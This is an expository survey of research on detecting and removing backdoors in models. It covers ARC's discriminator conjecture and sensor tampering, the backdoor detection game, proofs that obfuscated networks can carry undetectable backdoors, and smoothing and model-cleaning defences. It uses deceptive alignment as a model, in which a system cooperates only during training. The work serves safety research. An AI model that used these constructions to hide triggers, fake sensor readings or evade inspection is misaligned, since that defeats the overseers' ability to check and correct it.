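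Constructing a discriminator shows that one exists, but one can exist without any feasible way to construct it. An overseer needs to be able to construct it, because knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone check a plan. In the primality case, a discriminator exists, but nobody has a general method that would turn the Fermat test into the Rabin–Miller test. A discriminator also exists for the obfuscated circuit, but the 2024 result rules out constructing it.

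Christiano agreed that construction was implausible as Benton had stated it, and proposed a weaker version in which the algorithm that writes P also receives some advice, which must be no harder to learn than M. For the obfuscated circuit, the advice could be the plain program C₀ or just the key K. Christiano warned that this wording wasn't exactly right. A slightly more formal version requires a program that takes the model, an explanation of the mechanism and some advice, and returns a discriminator. The advice must be shorter than the model and the explanation combined.

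The condition on the advice makes this a claim about training. If it holds, anyone with the resources to train a model also has the resources to train its discriminator. Without the condition, the claim would be nearly trivial, because the advice could be the finished discriminator.

Christiano still focused mostly on whether discriminators always exist. The difficulty of proving existence seemed to him the main reason to doubt the version with advice. If existence fails, somebody should be able to find an example, and if it always holds, knowing why would probably give researchers some idea of how to construct discriminators. Benton suspected that existence fails for circuits in general but holds for sensor tampering, in which case researchers would need to find out what makes tampering special.

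### Is the plain program as easy to find?

Christiano defended the use of advice by arguing that finding the plain program is as easy as finding the obfuscated circuit, so a training method that can find one can find the other. The argument is clearest for exhaustive search. Suppose the obfuscated circuit is determined by a 100-bit plain program and 400 random bits used by the obfuscator. Finding the plain program by trying every possibility takes at most 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰. Finding one particular obfuscated circuit by trying every combination of program and random bits can take 2⁵⁰⁰ attempts, 2⁴⁰⁰ times as many.

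That comparison is a little unfair, because the search can stop at any obfuscated circuit that computes the same function. All 2⁴⁰⁰ choices of the random bits give such a circuit, so about one combination in 2¹⁰⁰ will do. By this count, an obfuscated version is exactly as hard to find as the plain program. In practice it would be harder, because a search through circuits would also have to check those that no obfuscator would produce. Either way, someone who could find C by exhaustive search could also have found C₀. If they tried short programs first, they would have found C₀ and stopped before reaching C.

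The argument fails when someone plants the circuit, because the planter doesn't have to search for it. She writes the 100-bit program herself, flips 400 coins and runs the obfuscator, which takes polynomial time. She therefore has the advice from the start. A defender who receives only C would have to search for the program, which would take up to 40,000 years on a billion machines that each try a billion programs per second. The attacker in the 2024 proof has the same advantage as the planter, because she begins with the plain function and its key.

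Showing the defender how the attacker built the circuit could offset the attacker's advantage. ARC suggested studying a version of its backdoor game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching a network train. By 2026 this approach had become part of ARC's plan for dealing with obfuscation.

In ordinary training, no one plants a secret they already know. But gradient descent takes small steps instead of searching exhaustively, so it can miss a short program if no series of small improvements leads there. For example, it typically fails to learn a parity of many bits, even though solving a set of linear equations quickly reveals which bits count. It fails because small changes to the weights barely affect the error. Gradient descent might likewise find a large, tangled network and never find a short program that computes the same function,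 and the counting argument doesn't rule this out.

The primality case has a further difficulty. The advice for an obfuscated circuit is something the circuit was made from, but the Rabin–Miller test is a separate discovery that isn't contained in the Fermat test, and it is somewhat more complicated. If, again as an illustration, the Fermat test takes 200 bits to describe and a better test takes 230, an exhaustive search for the better test would take about a billion times as long. Someone could easily have enough computing power to find the Fermat test but not the better one.

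Christiano hoped to close this gap by describing the better test as a change to the Fermat test. For example, the advice might specify which parts of the Fermat test to randomise. If the change took only 50 bits to describe, searching for it would take almost no computation compared with finding the Fermat test. The AKS test looks most suitable, since it is roughly the Fermat test with a + X in place of a. Christiano knew of no obvious way to do this, but considered it plausible that someone could find one. He still thought a fully automatic method was a lot to ask, because it would have to rediscover something that mathematicians learned only in the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers. Even if it did, gradient descent might learn one test more easily than the other.

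### Searching for the model and its explanation together

ARC proposed learning the advice during training, as an explanation of the model's behaviour. In the vault example, the explanation would describe what inside the network makes it predict a picture of the diamond so often. It would have to be specific enough to cover the predictions that come from a real diamond but not those that come from tampering. Humans would not need to be able to read it, so the goal is easier in one respect than that of much interpretability research, which usually looks for explanations that people can understand.

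If someone could define precisely what counts as an explanation and write a program to score one, finding explanations would become a search problem, and a computer could work on it. In 2022 ARC had no such definition, but it argued that the search might be affordable. Its argument starts from the hope that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. ARC hoped that an argument with at most 175 billion parameters could explain, for example, why the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its output. The argument then covers three ways of finding a model, each closer to real training:

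1. With exhaustive or random search, the time needed depends on the number of parameters. If the explanation has no more of them than the model, finding it takes no longer.
2. With local search, the trainer repeatedly tries small random changes to the model and keeps those that help. Suppose there is already a good explanation for the model at step N. To keep up, the change to the explanation at step N + 1 must be no larger than the change to the model.
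3. Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but ARC thought it very plausible that an argument that works for local search would extend to it.

The second step is demanding because it has to hold throughout training. If a typical change to the model takes 20 bits to describe, random search needs about a million attempts to find it. Finding a 20-bit change to the explanation would take about as many attempts, but a 30-bit change would take about a billion. If that happened at every training step, finding the explanation would take a thousand times as much computation as training the model.

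ARC itself found a counterexample to the starting assumption. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for some regularity on the grid might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. An explanation can be longer than the rules by any amount.

Gliders suggest a way around this. They have a noticeable effect on the grid only because they often arise by chance from randomly filled cells. A search that examines as many random cells as the simulation does will therefore find gliders about as quickly as the simulation produces them. The explanation is too long to learn alongside the rules, but a search can find it with less compute than it takes to run the model once. ARC therefore changed its conjecture to say that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding the model and running it.

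This repair works for patterns that turn up often by chance. It's less clear what happens if a rare pattern matters a lot, and tampering may well be rare. ARC acknowledged it had shown only that the conjecture looked plausible and had no clear known counterexample.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, argues that explaining a model could take far more compute than training it. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing that connects the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search for the best explanation might therefore use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never used, before it reached anything related to deception. To avoid this, the scoring would have to reward explaining only what the model has learned,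 and the researcher saw no way to define that. A reply from ARC in 2026 describes a more ambitious plan, in which a single explanation, about as large as the model, develops alongside it during training.

ARC regarded the discriminator as the more basic problem. If no efficient discriminator exists, no explanation can supply one. Christiano also expected that if someone understood why discriminators can always be found, a similar argument would work for explanations. He therefore worked on discriminators first, looking for hard cases and trying to turn the Fermat test into a correct primality test automatically.

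### How likely is the conjecture to be true?

In 2022 Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He considered that high enough to make the conjecture a priority until someone ruled it out.

He doubted the conjecture mainly because it claims so much. It covers every circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and the study of dynamical systems as well as for neural networks, and he had never seen anything quite like it. In the conjecture's favour, it would be strange if some structure inside a circuit affected the output without leaving a detectable trace. However, existing mathematics comes close to this. The Fermat test can show that a number has factors without revealing them, and a determinant can show that a suitable choice of entries exists without identifying it.

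The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. One can always dismiss a proposed counterexample by saying that its two mechanisms are really one, as may be true of 561 and the primes. According to a 2026 ARC post, nobody has yet turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

Practical results don't settle the conjecture either. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that can distinguish several anomalous mechanisms within one model. This is encouraging for networks that people train, but the conjecture also has to hold for the hardest circuits anyone could construct.

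### Is the Fermat case only a lack of ability?

One objection to Christiano's use of the Fermat test is that the test's failure has nothing to do with hidden mechanisms. If the training data contain no Carmichael numbers, a model can't learn from them to treat those numbers differently from primes. The objector compared this to a thief who interferes with cameras through some unknown physical effect. A model trained on data with no sign of the effect can't predict it, and the remedy, as usual, is to catch an example and train on it. On this view, there is also no need to worry that the AI system will use the effect itself, since it can't use a method it hasn't learned.

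Christiano replied that the system doesn't need to know about the method. It can run the Fermat test on one number after another until one passes, and output a Carmichael number without having any concept of one. In the same way, a planner can try one action after another until the model predicts good pictures. He was worried about tampering that the model predicts correctly, using the same general laws it learned from ordinary situations, when nothing in its computation distinguishes tampering from success. He wasn't worried about effects that the model can't predict, because a search guided by its predictions wouldn't select for them.

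I think the reply succeeds, given its assumption that such a model is possible.

The objector doubted that this problem would arise. A model that simulates the physical events in the vault would represent a thief at work differently from an undisturbed room, and good enough interpretability tools should find the difference. For the problem to arise, the model would have to predict the pictures without representing this difference, just as the Fermat test runs without finding the factors of 561. Christiano agreed that such a model would be bizarre, but wanted either a proof that it can't occur or a way to measure whether it is occurring.

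The objector's remedy of catching an example and training on it assumes that the first successful tampering does no irreparable harm and that somebody notices it. It also assumes that an efficient discriminator exists for training to find. One exists for Carmichael numbers, although gradient descent might not discover it from labelled examples alone.

### If the conjecture is false

ARC also considered what to do if some mechanisms turn out to be impossible to tell apart. The most direct option is to make the cameras so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier than faking the footage. People could install many different sensors, use AI systems to look for weaknesses in them, and reject any plan whose recorded results look at all suspicious. ARC disliked depending on this. If a sensor reading is whatever is recorded in a data centre, anyone who seizes the data centre can rewrite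 it. The most capable systems would also be constantly looking for a way past the defences, and only the defenders' greater physical power would stop them.

A less demanding option is to make the sensors hard enough to fool that nobody does it by accident. Any plan that fools them must then come from a process that was aiming to, and an inspector might detect that aim in whatever proposed the plan, even if the model that predicts the pictures contains no sign of it. But a proposer might also find successful plans without distinguishing between fooling the sensors and achieving the real outcome. Christiano couldn't easily turn the primality example into a case of this, which gave him some hope that it is a different problem.

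ARC's remaining idea was to show that realistic models represent their surroundings in too much detail for the problem to arise. The fact that a number is prime has little internal structure for a model to represent, but a person in front of a camera has a great deal, and a model that predicts people well probably represents much of it. If researchers could define this kind of detailed representation and check for it during training, they could rule out cases like the Fermat test for a particular model without proving anything about all circuits.

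## 2024 to 2025: detecting or removing a backdoor without extracting it

Nobody could prove or refute Christiano's conjecture while "mechanism" had no precise definition. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues posed a related question that doesn't require defining the term. An attacker starts with one function and makes a second that differs from it on a secret trigger and almost nowhere else. A defender receives one of the two functions and a single input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger. This is run-time recognition, so the defender never has to extract the trigger.

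### The game

Both functions come from a class that the two players know, such as all circuits up to a certain size. Each function reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1. The game has five moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over the inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on a random input from D it may disagree with f with probability at most ε.
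4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more random inputs from D.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is correct for f, and rejecting is correct for f*.

The defender also wins if the attacker's choice of f* breaks the rules. Christiano and colleagues call a class ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

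The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Consider the functions that each output 1 on a single 128-bit string and 0 everywhere else, with all inputs equally likely. The attacker picks the function for some string s, and the random trigger drawn afterward is almost certainly not s. Since f outputs 0 on the trigger, f* must be the one function in the class that outputs 1 there. The defender will almost always win by rejecting whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input.

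Now suppose the attacker sees x* before choosing f. The attacker can then remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, by letting f be the function for x* and f* the function for some other random string. In both cases the defender receives a function with a random secret string and an unrelated random input, so it can only guess whether the function is f or f*.

### Detection with unlimited computation

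With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on how varied the class is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters, meaning that for every way of labelling those inputs with zeros and ones, some function in the class produces those labels. The class of functions that output 1 on exactly one string has dimension 1, since none of them outputs 1 on two strings. The class of parity functions on 128 bits has dimension 128. ARC describes the VC dimension of neural networks as similar to their number of parameters.

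Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win with probability approaching 1 if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. In their method, the defender learns the original function again and takes a vote. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses an algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth to predict the answer on the given input from those examples alone. If f and f* agree on all the examples, the result is a prediction of f's answer even when the defender holds f*, so a prediction that differs from the suspect function's answer is evidence of a backdoor.

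More examples make the prediction more accurate, but also make it more likely that f and f* disagree on at least one of them. The defender uses about 1/(5ε) examples, which keeps the chance of a disagreement to at most one in five. The defender then repeats the prediction with fresh examples and takes a majority vote, so bad samples are very unlikely to determine the result.

Suppose d is 1,000 and f* differs from f on one input in a million. Each prediction uses about 200,000 examples and is wrong on at most 0.5% of inputs if the examples are clean. The defender provably wins at least 98.5% of the time (1 − 15dε), and no method can guarantee more than about 99.95% (1 − (d − 1)ε/2). To hold the defender to that limit, the attacker takes a shattered set of d inputs, gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, and labels those at random. If the trigger is one of these rare inputs, the attacker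 flips its label and changes nothing else in the set, and the defender can only guess because the flipped label is still random.

The vote works because such a small ε forces the attacker to choose a strange function, while learning from a limited sample gives a more normal one. Instead of learning a function, the defender can pick one at random from the class, with a probability that falls exponentially with its distance from the suspect function, and do almost as well.

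ARC argues that this is the relevant range for trained models. If f and f* disagreed on more than about one in d inputs, and the training set had about as many examples as the model has parameters, the training set would include some of those disagreements and training would correct them. A backdoor that survives training should therefore be triggered rarely enough to be detectable in principle. However, the prediction algorithm takes exponential time.

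### Efficient learning gives efficient defence

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if the defender can win with confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, provided ε is below some inverse polynomial in the same quantities. Without that limit on ε, even a defender with unlimited computing power would fail.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender uses the same vote, with an efficient learner in place of the slow algorithm. The proof uses a little over 900 votes for 99% confidence. The defense works for any input distribution the attacker chooses, because a PAC learner must work on every distribution.

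Defence can also be easy when learning is hard. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary public table of random bits that every program can read. Each n-bit key K defines a function whose value on x is the table entry for K followed by x. On uniformly random inputs, any two of these functions disagree about half the time, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by always accepting. But no efficient learner can predict the functions, because the entries it has seen don't help it predict the others and 2ⁿ keys are too many to try.

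That example is unsatisfying because no attack is possible. Christiano and colleagues therefore let each function have one exception, written in its description. This leaves the functions as hard to learn as before but lets the attacker insert a backdoor. The defender can detect the backdoor by checking whether the given input is the exception.

They conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the imaginary table if one-way functions exist. But two keys of a pseudorandom function might give nearly the same function, which would let the attacker switch from one to the other. They also have no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Their candidate is Boolean formulas, which Kearns and Valiant showed are hard to learn if RSA is secure, but nobody knows whether formulas can be defended.

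### Why circuits cannot be defended efficiently

For polynomial-size circuits, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist.

The attacker makes all inputs equally likely, picks a random key K for a puncturable pseudorandom function with one output bit, and lets f be an obfuscated circuit that computes this function. After receiving x*, the attacker punctures K at x*, which leaves a key that can compute the function on every other input. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key on those inputs and outputs a hard-coded wrong bit on x*. It therefore disagrees with f on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

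To show that the defender can't distinguish the two cases, the proof starts with the pair (f, x), where x is a fresh random input, and turns it into (f*, x*) in three steps:

1. Replace x with x*. The attacker chose f without knowing x*, and x* is as random as x, so the two pairs have exactly the same distribution.
2. Replace f with the obfuscation of a circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct bit for x*. This circuit computes the same function as the original, so once the attacker has padded the circuits to equal size, iO makes the change undetectable.
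3. Replace the correct bit with the wrong one. To anyone who has only the punctured key, the correct bit looks like a coin flip, and so does its opposite.

The third step changes the function, so iO alone can't justify it. If a defender could notice the change, someone with the punctured key and an unknown bit could build the circuit around that bit, obfuscate it and give it to the defender. The defender's answer would help show whether the bit came from the pseudorandom function or a coin flip. This test would be efficient because the obfuscator is, so it would contradict the security of the punctured key.

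A defender with unlimited time would win this game easily. If each circuit is described by R bits, the class contains at most 2ᴿ functions and its VC dimension is at most R. With a billion-bit description and 128-bit inputs, 15dε is about 4 × 10⁻²⁹. So the trigger leaves enough evidence to identify it, but a polynomial-time defender can't use that evidence.

The attacker also benefits from choosing the original function, f. In the game f is obfuscated too, so one objection that Goldwasser and colleagues raised in 2022, that an obfuscated network would stand out, doesn't apply. A buyer who expected an ordinary trained network would be suspicious of both f and its backdoored version.

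Kaneko proved that an attacker who can only mislabel training data is much weaker. The experiments used language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and hidden rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success at planting the rule and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together. Neither attacker nor defender did better than chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a problem related to learning with errors.

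### Checking how a decision tree reaches its answer

When the model is a decision tree, the defender can use a much faster method than learning. The tree tests one input bit at a time, goes left for 0 and right for 1, and outputs the label on the leaf the input reaches. Christiano and colleagues showed that, if inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to measure how deep that leaf is.

A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k of a decision tree with probability 2⁻ᵏ, where depth counts the different bits tested on the way. If the tree has at most 1,024 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf at depth 30 or more is at most 1,024 × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The defender rejects if the given input reaches depth 30 or more, so false alarms are very rare.

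The rule also catches triggers. Any input that agrees with x* on every bit that either f or f* tests when run on x* reaches the same two leaves as x*, so f and f* disagree on it. If the depths of these leaves add up to k, such inputs make up at least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. This fraction can't exceed ε, so if ε is below 2⁻⁶⁰, the two depths must add up to more than 60. Because the trigger is random, it almost certainly reaches a depth below 30 in f, so it must reach a depth above 30 in f*.

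Suppose f has 512 leaves, all at depth 9, and reads 128 bits. To change its answer on a single string, the attacker has to test the other 119 bits. This adds 119 leaves, which is well within the limit, but the trigger reaches depth 128.

The defender needs no examples and does about as much work as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from uniformly random examples alone. Efficient algorithms exist for learners that choose their own inputs, and the defender could use one because it can run the tree on any input. But these algorithms generally need at least as many queries as the input has bits, so measuring the depth is much faster.

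Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer on the given input, without running it on any other input. It comes close to what ARC wanted from anomaly detection, since the defender notices that the tree reached its answer by an unusual path. The proof assumes that inputs are uniformly random, or at least that their bits are independent.

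### A formula whose gates all look normal

One might try the same approach on Boolean formulas by recording the values that enter each gate and rejecting an input if any gate receives a combination that would be rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. In the version with four inputs, writing AND as multiplication and OR as ∨, the original formula is f = x₃x₄ and the backdoored one is

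f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying out the brackets gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄, so f* differs from f only on the input 1110. The general version extends this pattern to n inputs, and its only trigger is a string of ones followed by a zero. If the circuit computed x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ as a plain product, that product would equal 1 with probability only 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, and the check would detect this. In Read's version, every gate receives each possible combination of inputs with probability at least 1/8.

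The last input makes this possible. When it is 1, the result at each stage is the newest input bit, so the gates receive an ordinary mixture of zeros and ones. When it is 0, the result at each stage is the product of all the bits so far. The trigger is unusual because this product is still 1 late in the formula even though the last input is 0. No gate receives both values, so checking one gate at a time can't reveal the combination.

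Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting a formula before checking it. In this example, multiplying out the brackets exposes the long product, but they don't give a method that works for formulas in general.

### Where the analogy with deceptive alignment fails

ARC uses the game to model deceptive alignment, where f is a cooperative system, f* is one that behaves well only in training, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating. ARC considers the random choice of trigger the main flaw in this analogy, because a deceptive system would act on clues that it had left training, and which inputs contain such clues depends on the system's reasoning and training data. But if the attacker could choose the trigger freely, the defender would always lose, so ARC needs some limit on the attacker and doesn't know which one would be realistic.

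This affects some defences more than others. Learning plus voting works because a fresh sample is unlikely to include a random trigger. With deceptive alignment, the defender would train new models by much the same process that produced the deceptive one, so they might be deceptive too. Choosing a more normal function may not help either, because many methods for doing so might favour deception. ARC worries about this because planning towards a goal may be a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

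ARC expects mechanistic defences to transfer better. If a defender could recognise the part of a network that detects that training is over, it wouldn't matter how the trigger arose. So far the main example of such a defence uses the depth of a leaf in a decision tree, and decision trees are very different from neural networks.

ARC also proposes other versions of the game. The original function might have to come from training on a dataset, or the attacker might have limited computing power. The attacker might also be allowed to choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This would resemble a system that waits for evidence its trainers couldn't easily fake.

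### Averaging over nearby inputs

A buyer can also try to make a backdoor harmless without deciding whether there is one. One way is smoothing, the averaging over noisy copies of an input that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and the answers of the model h lie between −1 and 1. If h̃ is the averaged model, then for any two inputs x and y at distance ‖x − y‖,

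|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖.

So for any h, even one built maliciously, a small planted change to an input can't change the averaged answer much. The loss of accuracy depends on the task. If inputs are spread uniformly over a d-dimensional region, and the correct answer never changes by more than L times the distance an input moves, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d. About 2,000 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, regardless of d.

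The guarantee can be weak in practice. If d = 10,000, L = 1/1,000 and σ = 1, the error rises by at most 0.2, and the averaged answer moves by at most a quarter when the planted change is shorter than about 0.065. But the Fourier-feature trigger that changes 100 of 10,000 coordinates has length 20. The guarantee would cover that trigger only if σ were above 300, and the bound on the error would then be far larger than the whole range of answers. Smoothing might still work against such a trigger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

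Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows σ can also use larger changes, or add an error-correcting code to the signature backdoor so that its triggers survive the noise. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues described a more basic weakness. An attacker who wants a wrong answer on one input can make the model give that answer on all nearby inputs as well. Averaging over the neighbourhood then still gives the wrong answer, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

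### Cleaning a model without looking for a backdoor

The two-query repair of the parity circuit avoids that weakness because each query is a typical random input instead of a neighbour of the input being checked. In 2024 Goldwasser and colleagues extended the repair to other kinds of function. They define the attack broadly. Many functions are accurate enough to satisfy the buyer, and a backdoor is any malicious way of choosing among them. A cleaning method is secure if its result is essentially the same whichever of these functions the supplier chose.

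The buyer can check that the model is accurate with a modest number of labelled examples. The remaining assumption is that the correct answers have a suitable structure, which the supplier can't influence. This is almost the reverse of the game above, where the attacker chooses the distribution and the functions, and the trigger is drawn at random. Here the attacker may choose the input, but not the distribution or the correct answers.

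The first method gives the buyer a complete clean model. If we write each bit as 1 or −1, a parity becomes a product of some of the inputs, and every function of n bits is a weighted sum of such products. The majority of three bits, for instance, is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. The method works for functions whose weights are all either zero or at least some τ in absolute value, which Goldwasser and colleagues call Fourier-heavy functions.

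Suppose the correct answer is the majority of three of 128 bits, and the buyer doesn't know which three. Here τ is ½. If the supplier's model is wrong on at most one input in 576, each of its weights is within 1/6 of the true weight. The four products in the true function then have weights of at least 1/3 in size in the model, and all others have weights of at most 1/6. The buyer runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the model and lists the products with large weights, using a cutoff of 1/4. Any model this accurate gives the same list, however maliciously the supplier chose it. The buyer then estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples, so the supplier can't influence them.

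Decision trees of depth at most log n also qualify, as do all functions that depend on at most log n bits. The best general method that Goldwasser and colleagues cite for learning such functions from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, while cleaning a supplied model takes polynomial time. But the supplied model has to be very accurate. For 128-bit inputs, the proof allows at most one error in about 590,000, while the tax authority's model in their opening example is wrong one time in ten.

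The other methods clean one answer at a time, for tasks where the correct answer is a real number. Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of n real inputs drawn uniformly from a convex region. To find the answer at x, the buyer picks two random points on a straight line with x, queries the model at both, and uses the line through the two answers to compute the value at x. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers. The buyer needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning the function takes at least on the order of n examples.

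The buyer has to choose the second point so that each point on its own is uniform over the region. Suppose the region is a ball and x is its centre. A point picked uniformly along a radius has an even chance of being within half a radius of the centre, but in 100 dimensions that inner ball contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, so an attacker could corrupt it without affecting the model's accuracy. Correctly chosen points are nearly always close to the surface and to each other, so extending the line through them back to the centre magnifies small errors by a factor of order n. If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, the buyer can use some labelled examples to reduce this factor to n^0.9 and prevent the attacker from pushing answers systematically in one direction.

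For a polynomial of degree k, the buyer uses k + 1 points on the line instead of two. The errors can then grow by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ. With n = 100 inputs and degree 3, that is about 700 million, ignoring the constant factor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that growth of order n to some multiple of k is unavoidable in a related problem where the method must recover the true function.

They also show that when a task's correct answers have no structure, querying the supplier's model is no more useful than getting about the same number of additional labelled examples. All their methods treat the model as a black box, and they leave open whether a buyer who reads the weights could do better.

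### Help from a prover nobody trusts

Alek Westover's *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* (2025) changes the rules of the game in another way, by letting the defender, a human, question a powerful AI system that may be hostile. The human wants a copy of a good function g, such as a person's judgement. The AI supplies a copy f, which the human can read in full. The human can query g during a testing phase but not once f is in use, when they must flag dangerous inputs. If f is faithful and the AI has been honest, the human must flag no more than a small fraction of inputs. If f is wrong on a randomly chosen input x*, the human must flag x*.

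Westover proved that the human can win in polynomial time if both functions are circuits of some fixed polynomial size. This is consistent with the theorem on obfuscated circuits because here the human has the AI's help. Queries to g during testing wouldn't defeat the attack in that theorem, since f gives the same answers as g on every input except x*.

The proof is another form of learning plus voting:

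1. The human queries g on random inputs and considers the set S of all functions in the class that match every answer. With enough queries, every function in S agrees with g on nearly all inputs.
2. The AI states how many functions S contains and proves it by answering the human's questions. The human can check the proof without counting.
3. For each new input x, the AI has to prove that a large share of the functions in S give the same answer as f. If it can't, the human flags x.

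If a function takes 10,000 bits to describe, a million random queries ensure that, except with negligible probability, every function in S agrees with g on at least 99% of inputs. Since x* is random, nearly all of S will usually agree with g at x*. If f gives a different answer there, very few functions in S give the same answer as f, and even an AI with unlimited computing power can't prove that many do.

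The third step uses a protocol by Goldwasser and Sipser for proving that a set is large. The human picks a random way of assigning short codes to functions and a random target code, and the AI has to find a function in the set that has the target code. A large set probably contains one, while a much smaller set probably doesn't. The human can easily check that the AI's function matches the recorded answers and agrees with f on x. After several rounds, the human can distinguish a large majority from a small minority.

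The AI would need far more computing power than any real system has. In the example with 10,000-bit descriptions, the obvious way to find the size of S is to check 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions. The AI would also have to supply a proof for every input while the model is in use, although the human could send all the random choices in advance so that each proof takes a single message. Westover lists removing both requirements among the steps needed to make the method useful. The proof that the method works covers only one bad input, but Westover thinks it may be easy to extend to several. Westover also wants to let the AI choose the bad input, which the present proof doesn't allow because a hostile AI could look for one of the rare inputs on which most functions in S are wrong.

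## 2024 to 2026: backdoors proved undetectable in deep networks

The white-box proofs of 2022 covered only networks with a single hidden layer. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers extended them to deep networks, in one case with a guarantee that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. Each proof compares the backdoored model with some kind of honest model, and the main disagreement is whether anyone would produce such an honest model in practice.

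### Obfuscating a whole network

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every honest network is obfuscated, so obfuscation alone attracts no suspicion. In its "honest obfuscated pipeline", a company trains a network by any method, obfuscates it and releases only the obfuscated version. The company might do this to protect trade secrets, or because a network's weights can reveal parts of its training data.

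Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) applies to Boolean circuits, so the method first converts the network into a circuit that reads the first k binary digits of each input. It then obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Dropping the remaining digits causes a small error. If the network's output never changes by more than L times the largest change in any input coordinate, the circuit's output is off by at most L/2ᵏ. For L = 1,000 and k = 30, that is less than one millionth. Converting the circuit back into a network adds an error a few times as large.

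Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if iO and one-way functions exist, every such pipeline has a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect, even by reading all the weights. The owner can force a chosen output with an arbitrarily small change to the input, and people who watch this happen can't learn to do it themselves. No backdoor from 2022 was both undetectable from the weights and hard to copy. The signature backdoor was visible in the weights, and the Fourier-feature backdoor was easy to copy.

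Goldwasser and colleagues had considered iO too weak for this purpose because the honest and backdoored models compute different functions. The new proof compares both with a third circuit. The backdoored circuit differs from the honest one only on inputs that contain a secret seed, which it recognises by checking that a pseudorandom generator maps the seed to a particular string. As in the proof by Sahai and Waters, the third circuit replaces this string with a random one that almost certainly no seed produces. The third circuit then computes the same function as the honest one, so iO makes those two indistinguishable, and the security of the generator makes the third circuit indistinguishable from the backdoored one.

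A hard logic puzzle with a secret solution could not replace the generator, because for any particular puzzle, some inspector has the solution built in. As with TrojanNets, the proof needs a problem that is hard on random instances, not just in the worst case.

A buyer could block this backdoor without being able to detect it in the model. The trigger sits in the last digits of the input, so the buyer could round every input before running the model, and could recognise an attack whenever rounding changed the answer sharply. The buyer would still not know whether a model contained a backdoor until someone used it. Kalavasis and colleagues write that attackers could modify the construction to withstand the defences proposed so far.

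The theorem has limited practical relevance for now because nobody releases obfuscated networks. Bogdanov and colleagues call these honest models contrived, and iO takes too much computation to be practical. The 2017 implementation handled only 32 input bits, while a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical" and ask whether something weaker than iO would be enough. The theorem would matter more if companies started obfuscating models for privacy, since buyers would then have to accept networks that could contain undetectable backdoors.

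They also extend the result to language models, where the input has no last digits to alter. They assume there is a way to hide a code in ordinary text, such as a pattern of deliberate typing errors. This version of the backdoor can be copied, and they leave open how to prevent that.

### Inputs that a model cannot tell apart

The theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues, from July 2026, needs no obfuscation. It covers networks that meet three constraints:

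- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, whose entries come from a standard normal distribution. Since m is smaller than n, the layer compresses the input. Training never changes it.
- The later layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they multiply every distance by at least some a > 0 and at most some b. The ratio b/a is their distortion, β.
- The inputs are lists of integers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

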